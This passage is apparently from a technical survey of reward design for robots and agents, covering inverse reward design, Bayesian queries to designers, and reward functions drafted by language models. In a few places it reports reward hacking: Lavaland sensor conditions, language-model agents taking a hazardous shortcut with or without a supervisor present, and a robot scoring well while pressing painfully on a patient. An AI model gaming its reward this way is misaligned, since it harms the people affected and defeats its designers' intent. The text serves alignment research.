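As in the earlier yard, a robot that plans for the average crosses the lava and one that plans for the worst case goes round it. The cautious robot would also take the detour, and lose 14 points, if the patch turned out to be gold worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The proxy contains no evidence about either material, so a robot that relies on it alone can't both avoid the lava and collect the gold.

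Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Inverse reward design can establish how much better one route is than another, but not where zero lies on the scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior stays the same if the agent adds a constant to every feature in the training environment. Ortega (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* for agents whose behaviour changes by Bayesian updating. The updates determine relative incentives, but they determine absolute rewards only up to a baseline.

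This ambiguity doesn't matter to a robot that plans for the average, since moving the zero changes every route's average by the same amount, but it can reverse the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case. If crossing the lava counts as zero under every candidate, the detour is worth 6, −4 or −14, and the robot crosses the lava to avoid a possible −14. If the detour counts as zero, crossing is worth −6, 4 or 14, and the robot takes the detour to avoid a possible −6. In general, if one option counts as zero under every candidate, the robot chooses it unless some other option is at least as good under all of them.

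Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for zero reward. One was the starting state, which tends to make the robot stay where it is when the candidate rewards disagree strongly. Another was the average training features, which makes the robot try to reproduce what it would have experienced in training. In this example, the detour crosses four cells of dirt, the same number as the training route, so the robot takes the detour.

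The third method subtracts from each route's return the logarithm of the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all routes. This logarithm is close to the best route's return, so each route's score is roughly how far it falls short of the best. At worst, crossing the lava falls short by 6 and the detour by 14, so this robot crosses the lava. It is cautious about missing gold as well as hitting lava. The average training features worked best in the researchers' tests, probably because the training and test maps were so similar. The researchers expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

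They also compared two ways of finding the worst case. Suppose the robot has drawn two candidate rewards from its posterior, one with lava worth −10 and mud +10, and the other with the values reversed. A route with one cell of each totals 0 under both candidates, so it looks safe if the robot takes the lowest total for the whole route. If the robot takes the lowest value for each cell separately, the same route scores −20. The cell-by-cell method is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more reliable in the tests. It needs only one sampled candidate that penalizes lava and another that penalizes mud, whereas the whole-route method needs a single candidate that penalizes both.

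Liu and colleagues define their worst-case method so that every true reward it considers has the same average under the reference policy, which fixes the reference point. They also try to limit excessive caution, because if the true reward can be any function with a given correlation to the proxy, the worst case may be a reward that no designer would want. One version of their method therefore considers only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. When the true reward was a sum of the features in the proxy, this version had the best worst-case return. Its advantage shrank when the true reward used features the proxy had left out, while the unrestricted version's results changed little. Using a list of known features makes the robot less cautious, but the list can't include features the designer forgot, such as the lava.

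Designers can also use the restricted method to find which features the trained policy is most likely to sacrifice, because the method produces the set of weights under which the policy does worst. They can then revise the proxy.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) learns a posterior over terrain rewards from demonstrations alone, without a proxy reward. It then selects a single cautious set of weights during training, so the robot avoids terrain whose reward is uncertain.

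### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, the grid world from which the example of the robot in the yard was adapted. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment:

| Condition | What the robot senses | How lava can mislead it |
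|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, which agreed about every cell in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | A reward fitted to the three known terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
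| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no label for lava |

In the last two conditions, the designer's intended scores were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains. In every condition, they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

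Robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that maximised the proxy literally. When a robot has two sensors, it treats rewards that rely on either one as equally probable, so it goes to a target on which both sensors agree. The method also worked with raw observations, even though the robot had no feature for lava. Many linear rewards fit dirt, grass and the target about equally well but disagree about lava, so a robot that plans for the worst of them gives lava a low score.

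Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The inverse reward design robot did worse because its calculations about training used the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear transformation of the observations. The method had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. The first part is much easier with raw observations.

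These results show that the inference can work, but the measure favours caution. It counts only lava entries, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly, and it does not show how much reward the cautious robots gave up. The researchers also chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the first two conditions, so the results for those conditions come from the planner that had already performed best on them.

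The three NeurIPS 2017 reviewers of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liked the idea but had reservations. One called the test problems toys and wanted a real problem with a reward supplied by a person. Another found the notation for the normalising constant confusing and asked how to choose the prior, though the researchers' reply cleared up most of the confusion. The third asked whether the method needed its maximum-entropy assumption, under which the designer expects the robot to choose trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their proxy reward. This reviewer also questioned the description of the proxies as chosen uniformly at random. The published version still uses random proxies in the first two conditions. Because nobody wrote these proxies to produce good behaviour, those conditions test the inference and the planning but not the designer model.

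Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. The method has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is too slow for complex environments. It can't work well unless some reward among the candidates is close to the true one. For example, if the robot sensed terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wants. They also assume a simple kind of error, but people may make systematic mistakes.

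### Prior knowledge from language models

The robot in the yard treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad, although almost anyone would know it is bad. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about lava, so it could in principle supply a more informative prior. That would also help with the gold, since the robot would no longer have to treat every unfamiliar material as a possible disaster.

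In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompts included the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but didn't describe the goal. The models recognised that the tiles marked L were lava, but when the layout of the lava changed, they scored between −54.7 and −6.5 on average, compared with a possible score of about 40. In one run, GPT-5-mini misjudged its position relative to a gap in the lava and moved into a lava tile. It had recognised the danger, so better inference about the reward wouldn't have prevented this failure.

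The results are more encouraging for a boat race in the same set of grids, where the hidden true reward measured progress around the course. Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred the task from the grid alone and scored 48.4, close to the best possible. The Instruct version of the same model scored −9.1, and telling it to complete laps raised its score only to 22.0. In another grid, every model took a shorter path through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. Knowledge from training can improve a prior, but it is too uneven to replace the designer's evidence.

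Other researchers apply the same Bayesian tools to language models' rewards. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning with several reward models, each representing a different hypothesis about the reward. The method weights their scores by posterior probability and is deliberately conservative, which matters because a weighted average alone would hide disagreement between the models, as it did in the lava example. The models in such a group, called an ensemble, may also all make the same error. Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble in their language-model experiment and found only a limited gain in true reward over the reference policy.

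*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers objectives from a language model's behaviour rather than from a designer's reward. It uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to recover a distribution over the objectives that could explain the behaviour, instead of a single best guess.

### A written reward as one choice among many

The noisily rational formula fits other choices besides writing a proxy. To apply it to other kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. They call the link between an option and its behaviour the grounding.

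| What the person does | Options they had | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | The two runs | The preferred run |
| Demonstrates a task | Every run they could have shown | The demonstrated run |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying still from then on |
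| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | A random run that fits the instruction |
| Writes a proxy | Every proxy they could have written | The runs that the proxy produces in training |

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula's exponential form by considering a person who settles for options that are good enough. Suppose we know only how far this person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it makes the fewest additional assumptions. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. If β is very large, each choice rules out every reward under which another option would have been better.

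The common form makes it easy to combine evidence. If the choices are independent once the true reward is fixed, the agent multiplies their probabilities. After reading the dirt proxy, the robot in the training yard assigns a probability of 0.88 to the hypothesis that the true reward penalizes grass. If a person then prefers the dirt route to the grass route, the probability rises to 0.98 with β = 1. If the person prefers the grass route, it falls back to 0.5.

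Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They considered 1,371 possible sets of weights. A proxy with equal weights produced the right movements in two training environments, but so did many other sets, and some of those led to bad movements in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining set produced the right movements in all four environments. The feedback came from known true weights and contained no errors, so real people would probably need to give more.

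The agent usually has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can distort the inference, as the example with ten proxies showed. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people might infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, most of them robot-movement or driving tasks. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which assign a reward to a whole group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. These two generally led to the best policies. A description is the closest of the six to a written reward, so the result is encouraging for reward designers. However, the simulated descriptions gave the average true reward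 for each of 10,000 groups, and no person could supply that many accurate numbers.

Which kind of feedback is most informative depends on how much of it the agent can get. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback. A demonstration implies that the chosen run is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison tells the agent about only one alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward furthest, because a person can compare any two runs, including two bad ones. Jeon and colleagues saw the same pattern in their grid worlds, where demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later.

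Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. With error-free feedback and a linear reward, each piece of feedback shows only that one run is at least as good as another, so it constrains only the weights of features on which the two runs differ. If no possible run touches lava, no demonstration, comparison or correction can provide any information about the lava weight. Inverse reward design leaves the same gap when the training yard has no lava.

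Their remedy is to choose environments whose possible runs differ in complementary ways, then choose feedback within them. They tested this on grids with lava, where the true reward weights were −8 for standing on lava and −2 for being next to it. On layouts held out from teaching, rewards learned this way led to almost no regret, while rewards learned from feedback drawn at random from the training layouts led to some. When the feedback was random, stopping the robot taught it more than comparing runs did. People would mostly stop a robot that was about to enter lava, whereas two random runs seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

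In this test the teacher knew the true reward, and the training layouts contained lava. The method therefore helps a robot cope with new arrangements of familiar terrain, but not with terrain the teacher never thought to include. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such cases to require follow-up questions to the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with repeated questions to the designer.

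## Asking the designer for further rewards

A well-written proxy shows the agent which behaviour the designer likes best in the training environment. It reveals much less about how the designer would rank everything else. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who is setting up a program to buy plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. Suppose the training environment offers three flights:

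| Flight | Price | Stops | Overnight | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 1 | Yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| B | $7 | 0 | Yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| C | $8 | 1 | No | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice's first proxy penalises only the price, and the program picks flight A. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the program switches to flight B, and she considers the job done. The proxy still has no penalty for night flights. Later the program chooses between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8. It buys the overnight ticket, which has a total penalty of 9 under Alice's intended reward, compared with 8 for the day flight.

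Inverse reward design would not have prevented this. Suppose the agent already knows about the stop penalty and considers night penalties of $0 and $3 equally likely. Flight B is the best flight in both cases, so Alice would very probably write a proxy that picks it. With β = 1 and one possible proxy for each flight, the probability that she does so is 98 percent if the night penalty is $0 and 94 percent if it is $3. The posterior probability that Alice minds night flights is therefore 49 percent, down from 50. The agent expects a night penalty of about $1.50, which is less than the $2 saving, so it buys the overnight ticket.

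To find out more, the agent needs either proxies for other environments or choices between behaviours that are not the best.

### One reward for each environment

Designers usually write one reward for all their training environments at once, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, propose that the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, which they call independent reward design. The agent treats all the proxies as evidence about the same true reward. It multiplies its prior by the likelihood of each proxy, using the designer model from inverse reward design:

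P(R | R′₁, …, R′ₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(R′₁ | R, M₁) × … × P(R′ₙ | R, Mₙ)

M₁ to Mₙ are the environments. Multiplying is correct if the designer bases each proxy only on the true reward and that proxy's environment.

For example, take two yards in which dirt costs 1 per cell. Each has a route over two cells of grass. The alternative is four cells of dirt in the first yard and eight in the second. If grass really costs 3 per cell, the robot should take the dirt in the first yard and the grass in the second. A single proxy for both yards needs a grass cost between 2 and 4. A designer who works on one yard at a time can use any cost above 2 in the first and any cost below 4 in the second, and might write 10 and 0.5. Averaging those two numbers gives 5.25, which would send the robot the wrong way in the second yard. The likelihoods depend only on the behaviour each proxy produces, so they avoid this mistake.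 With β = 1, one possible proxy per route and equal priors on three candidate costs, they are:

| True cost of grass | Likelihood, first yard | Likelihood, second yard | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cell | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 3 per cell | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 5 per cell | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The robot then plans with the posterior mean, which here is exactly 3. This is simple, but it has the weakness shown in the lava examples. Ratner and colleagues note that a designer could instead combine the posterior with cautious planning.

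They compared independent design with ordinary joint design in two user studies. In the first, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. People also found it easier, and in the grid worlds their average rating for speed and ease was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for joint design.

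Part of independent design's advantage could have come from the Bayesian inference, which ordinary joint design lacks. To check, the researchers ran the same inference on the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but independent design still did better in both studies.

The studies left out one of the hardest parts of a real designer's job, which is working out what they want. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the best trajectory under a hidden true reward and asked them to find weights that reproduced it, so that differences of opinion about the task wouldn't affect the results.

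Three follow-up studies in the grid world, with 80 participants each, show that the advantage of independent design depends on how many of the five kinds of terrain each environment contains. Independent design tended to do better with three or four. The two processes did about equally well with two, where the trade-offs were easy under either process, and with all five, where the designer had to think about every weight in every environment.

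Independent design saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine, although its regret was lower overall. It did not significantly reduce regret when only a few rewards produced the right behaviour in each environment, because then even the separate problems were hard. So the process works best when each environment is simple but satisfying all of them at once is hard.

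### Choosing among a few rewards

Mindermann and colleagues keep a single training environment and restrict which proxies the designer can choose from. In the flight example, the agent could offer Alice two reward functions. Both subtract 1 per dollar of price and ignore stops, but one has no night penalty and the other has a night penalty of 3. Flight A scores highest under the first, and flight C under the second. Alice wants flight B, so she has to choose between two flights she doesn't want.

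She chooses the reward that picks flight C. If she didn't mind flying overnight, flight A would be better by $2, and she would choose this reward 12 percent of the time. If her night penalty is $3, flight C is better by $1, and she would choose it 73 percent of the time. The agent's probability that she minds night flights rises from 49 to 85 percent. It now expects a night penalty of about $2.60, more than the $2 saving, so it buys the daytime ticket.

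Such a question is called a query. To decide which query to ask, the agent calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer. This is the expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is minus the sum of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the true reward, because people don't always pick the better option. If two flights were equally good for Alice under every candidate reward, her answer would be a coin toss, so both terms would be one bit and the gain would be zero.

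For the query about flights A and C, the first term is 0.98 bits and the second is 0.68, so the gain is 0.30 bits. If Alice could choose a proxy for any of the three flights, the gain would be only 0.02 bits, because she would almost certainly choose flight B again.

The query about flights A and C is a discrete query, a short list of complete reward functions. If the designer makes no errors, choosing the best of ten proxies has ten possible outcomes, while comparing them two at a time can eventually reveal which of 3.6 million possible rankings is correct. Finding the most informative list takes a lot of computation, because a pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million lists of five. Mindermann and colleagues build the list one proxy at a time, adding whichever raises the gain most, which takes roughly 500 evaluations. They also compute in advance how each proxy in the pool would make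 the agent behave, so no planning is needed while the designer waits.

Long lists of unfamiliar reward functions could be hard to judge, especially if they differ in many weights. In a feature query, the agent instead fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one or few. The designer could move a slider and watch how the behaviour changes. The fixed weights determine which behaviours the slider switches between. For Alice, the agent could set the stop penalty to zero and ask only for the night penalty.

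Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of query on a shopping task with 100 flights and 20 features, and on a grid world with 20 hot or cold objects that the agent had to approach or avoid. They asked up to 20 queries and measured the regret from planning with the posterior mean in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even small queries chosen at random led to lower regret than repeated inverse reward design. Larger queries did better at first because the agent still had to learn which behaviour was best, and small ones became more useful once it knew that. Choosing queries by information gain improved the results substantially. The one-at-a-time method did as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

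The true reward can be more complicated than the proxies. In one test, it included hundreds of products of pairs of features, while the queries offered only weighted sums. Feature queries still worked well. But when the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, it became confident in the wrong answer and had high regret. Low uncertainty is therefore not a reliable sign that the agent can stop asking.

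The researchers simulated all the answers to these queries with the noisily rational formula, rather than asking people, and used the same formula, with the same β, for the inference. They also assumed that people would answer long queries as accurately as short ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, did something similar with eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between written reward functions for Singh and colleagues' grid world with food and water. The practitioners had to find rewards that fitted a domain expert's preferences, both with and without a score for how well each reward matched the expert's rankings of behaviour. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the reward's ranking matches the expert's minus the number on which it doesn't, all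 divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.

With the score, the practitioners succeeded 41 percent more often at selecting rewards that trained good policies, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Even specialists seem to find it hard to choose between reward functions by reading them. This supports Mindermann and colleagues' decision to design queries that people can answer by looking at behaviour. It also suggests that their simulated designer probably answered queries consisting only of weights more reliably than a person would.

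### Proposing environments where the proxy may fail

Alice could also have found her mistake if someone had shown her a different set of flights. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the search for such environments. The usual cycle of testing and revising may turn up the informative failures only after deployment, and He and Dragan try to bring them forward. Their loop has four steps:

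1. The designer writes a proxy for a starting set of environments.
2. The program updates its posterior over the true reward.
3. It draws candidate environments at random and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's next proxy in each one.
4. The designer receives the most informative environment, looks at what the robot does there and revises the proxy. The loop then returns to step 2.

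The revised proxy can cover all the environments so far or, as in independent reward design, only the new one.

The environments the program picks for their expected information gain also tend to be ones where the current reward fails. If every plausible true reward leads to the same behaviour in an environment, the designer's proxy for that environment will add almost no information about the true reward. An environment is useful when the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, so the current best guess has a good chance of being wrong there.

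He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane highway, with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance to other vehicles. They compared their method with proposing random environments and with proposing the most crowded ones, where the other cars and the cones start closest to the merging car.

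With simulated designers, the information-based method gave the lowest regret in new environments. One of its most useful proposals was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the robot car crashed. An engineer looking for difficult traffic would probably have skipped that road. The simulated designers were much noisier than the program assumed, which made this test somewhat harder than the one for active inverse reward design.

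He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving they preferred, in four rounds with each method. Nobody had written down a true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding or leaving the track. The information-based method led to the fewest violations. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the environments this method proposed than in the crowded ones, which means the proposed environments exposed more problems.

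Some of the proposals that experts rated most highly as edge cases broke none of the seven rules. In several, the car narrowly avoided a collision. A program that searched for rule violations would have missed these cases. However, the rule count can't show whether the final rewards matched what the experts wanted, because it ignores behaviour such as tailgating.

*CRED* (2026) also searches for informative environments, but asks people which of two trajectories they prefer instead of asking for a proxy. It uses an optimiser to search the space of environments, whereas He and Dragan choose the best of 64 random ones. A more efficient search would help their program, which takes about four minutes per proposal because it plans for 500 possible rewards in each of the 64 environments.

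### The demands on the designer

| | Independent reward design | Active inverse reward design | Assisted reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer does | Writes a proxy for each environment | Picks from a short list or sets a few weights | Revises the proxy after each new environment |
| What the method needs | Several fairly simple environments | One environment and a way to search for good queries | A simulator and a wide range of environments |
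| Who took part in the tests | 90 people in the main studies, who saw the desired trajectory | Simulated designers only | Simulated designers and 14 experts |

All three methods need features that can express the true reward, a program that can predict how a proxy will make the robot behave, and a person who can recognise good behaviour. Active inverse reward design probably requires the least effort from the designer per question, but it also has the weakest evidence that real people can answer its questions.

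A study of people tuning reward weights by hand gives a rough baseline for these methods. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The practitioners watched up to 15 pairs of clips, along with an expert's preferences, and could see how their current weights scored each clip. Five had no further help and changed the weights 50 times on average. The other six also saw the overall agreement score from the earlier study and averaged 44 changes.

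Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 20 percent of the time without the score and 63 percent with it. The first figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points. Allowing for rounding, this implies that one of the five people wrote a reward that worked every time and the other four people's rewards never worked. The study is small, but it shows that a practitioner can make dozens of adjustments and still end up with a reward from which the agent learns nothing useful.

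All three methods have the same gap as inverse reward design when no training environment contains lava. Assisted reward design comes closest to filling it. If one of the proposed yards contains lava, the designer can watch the robot walk into it and add a new feature to the proxy, and the program then recomputes its posterior from all the earlier proxies. But someone must already have included lava in the range of environments from which the program draws. He and Dragan say their method works best when this range includes everything the robot could meet after deployment.

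### Rewards drafted by language models

When a language model drafts the reward function, the designer can correct it by describing the changes in words instead of adjusting the weights, but someone still has to judge the resulting behaviour.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round and trained a policy on each. In each round, ten people watched 20 pairs of videos each, chose the better video in each pair and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work. The researchers turned these choices into chess-style ratings. GPT-4 then received the better reward functions and the feedback, and either changed one component or combined two functions. There were up to seven rounds, so a full run could use 1,400 comparisons.

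A new group of people then rated the final policies. In simulated driving, the version with human feedback scored 1575, the version with automatic feedback 1529, the version with a reward written by experts 1397, and a human driver 1586. On the usual chess scale, people would prefer the version with human feedback to the one with automatic feedback about 57 percent of the time, and to the one with the expert reward about 74 percent of the time. Human feedback helped, but automatic feedback already gave most of the advantage over the expert reward. The automatic feedback relied on a hand-written measure of success, which a designer may not have.

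A system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 needs much less human input. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to write reward functions for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could also interpret video, compared the agents and selected the best. One of the researchers watched this agent and wrote comments for the next round.

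| Version | Agents within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | Agents that also beat the expert-designed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drafts per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One draft per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten drafts per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The expert-designed agent in the last column is GT Sophy, which had beaten top human players. Human comments improved fair driving more than extra drafts did. With human comments and one draft per round, the system produced far more acceptable agents than the fully automatic version did with ten drafts. However, all the comments came from one researcher who knew the system well, and a typical player might not know which faults to mention.

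The model that compared the agents agreed with human judges 74 percent of the time, close to the 79 percent agreement among the judges themselves. So the automatic version probably had trouble because the language model's comments didn't identify what the chosen agent was doing wrong, rather than because the automatic version often picked the wrong agent.

Neither system estimates a posterior over the true reward. Each returns a reward function that worked in its simulator, and Alice's program got its proxy in much the same way. When Hazra and colleagues trained new policies with their best driving reward in heavier traffic, the cars lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps. The researchers suspect that the car's vision caused this, rather than the reward. Language models could also draft the candidates for a discrete query. This would combine readable proposals with an estimate of what remains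 uncertain.

People can also correct the list of features, which the other methods in this section mostly take as given. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot arm move wrongly and described the correction in words, and the robot updated the features behind its reward. It had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. As in the study by Ratner and colleagues, though, the participants could see the desired trajectory.

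Several systems from 2026 replace the human critic with another model. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to watch the trained policy, summarise its failures and revise the reward code. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, add a record of every reward tried, so the system can return to an earlier version if a revision makes things worse. They wanted to catch faults that don't show up in the score, such as a four-legged robot that earns a high reward for trotting while dragging its hind legs. People preferred the resulting behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, so the advantage ranged from almost none to moderate.

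*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found problems with such judges that appeared only when people checked the judges' work. A vision-language model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered, and some task descriptions were wrong. But people can't always judge a robot from video either. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks and at only 0.36 for tasks that involved assisting a patient. In one of these, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer asked to approve that robot needs to see the force readings as well as the video.

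## Where the assumptions about the designer fail

Inverse reward design and the query methods built on it treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The argument for doing this has five premises:

1. A single reward function expresses what the designer wants in both training and deployment.
2. This true reward is among the candidates the agent considers.
3. Designers usually write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, and their mistakes are random.
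4. The agent knows what the person was trying to do when they made their choice.
5. If the agent has several sources of evidence about the reward, they agree apart from random error.

If all five assumptions hold, the agent can use Bayes' rule to infer which rewards the designer probably meant. Each assumption fails in some situations, and the agent may then become confident in the wrong reward.

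### One reward for training and deployment

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, challenge the first premise with an example about two switches. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after pressing either. Suppose the supervisor wants the safe state but believes the left switch leads to it, when in fact the right one does. They will accept a reward only if they expect it to bring about the safe state, so it has to favour the left switch. A robot that maximises this reward ends up in the unsafe state. The supervisor would reject a reward that favours the right switch, even though it would work.

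Mechergui and Sreedharan's theorem generalises this. They call a reward human-sufficient if, given the person's beliefs about the world, every policy the person expects it to produce would meet all their expectations. They call it misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's actual world breaks an expectation. They prove that for some combinations of world, beliefs and expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that methods such as inverse reward design can't work in general, because no single true reward fits both the world as the person believes it to be and the robot's actual world.

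This conclusion seems too strong. The example works because the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could instead give 1 for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one, they would accept the reward, and the robot would press the right switch.

The agent can also infer the intended reward despite the supervisor's confusion if it knows about that confusion. Suppose the supervisor writes a proxy that favours the left-hand switch. The agent initially considers the supervisor equally likely to want either end state, with a true reward of 1 for the wanted one. If the agent uses the real wiring to interpret the proxy, then with β = 1 it concludes that the supervisor wants the unsafe state with a probability of 73 percent. If it uses the wiring the supervisor believes in, it assigns that probability to the safe state instead, and presses the right-hand switch. The agent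 therefore needs to know both what the designer believed when writing the proxy and what was true.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method also relies on knowing the person's beliefs, but it infers expectations instead of a reward. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. Their algorithm handles two kinds, goal states that the robot must visit and forbidden states that it must not:

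1. Using the person's beliefs about the world, the program considers all the policies that maximise the written reward. If none of them visits a state, that state may be forbidden. If all of them visit it, it may be a goal.
2. Using the robot's own model of the world, the program looks for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If it finds one, the robot follows it.
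3. Otherwise, the program identifies states that stand in the way and asks the person whether the robot really needs to visit or avoid them. It treats confirmed expectations as fixed, drops the others and searches again.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's method is cautious because it treats far more states as possibly forbidden than the person actually minds. In the yard, a designer who expects the robot to follow the dirt path writes a reward whose best policies never touch lava. Every lava cell is then possibly forbidden, and the robot asks before entering one. Inverse reward design can also keep the robot out of the lava, because it leaves the value of lava uncertain and a cautious planner avoids the risk. However, under Mechergui and Sreedharan's method the robot may also ask about harmless grass, and the method can flag lava cells only if they are among the states it compares.

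In tests on five kinds of grid world, the person was wrong about things like which doors the robot could use. The program asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid, and took less than four minutes on average even for the slowest problems. A rival query method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it skipped the Bayesian inference and instead rewarded every possible goal and penalised every state that might be forbidden, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

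The program also had a full description of the person's mistaken beliefs, and it got correct answers from the simulation rather than from people. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the beliefs from people's behavior. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to subgoals that people leave out because they understand the task differently from the agent.

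People's beliefs about the agent affect what they ask for. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes two paths, one better for an agent that acts perfectly and the other for an agent that makes mistakes. A person who overestimates the agent may choose the first path for an agent that can't follow it safely. In the paper's experiment, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities caused a statistically significant change in their preferences.

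### The true reward is among the candidates

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates on the agent's list. If the true reward isn't on the list, most of the probability can still go to one candidate, because that candidate only has to fit better than the others.

Suppose the robot's training yard again has a route over four cells of dirt and another over two cells of grass. Dirt carries a penalty of 1 per cell, and the robot considers two possible penalties for grass, 1 and 3. In fact, the designer's penalty is 3 for wet grass and 1 for dry grass, but the robot has no feature for wetness. The designer writes a separate proxy on each of ten days and always chooses the one that leads to the better route that day.

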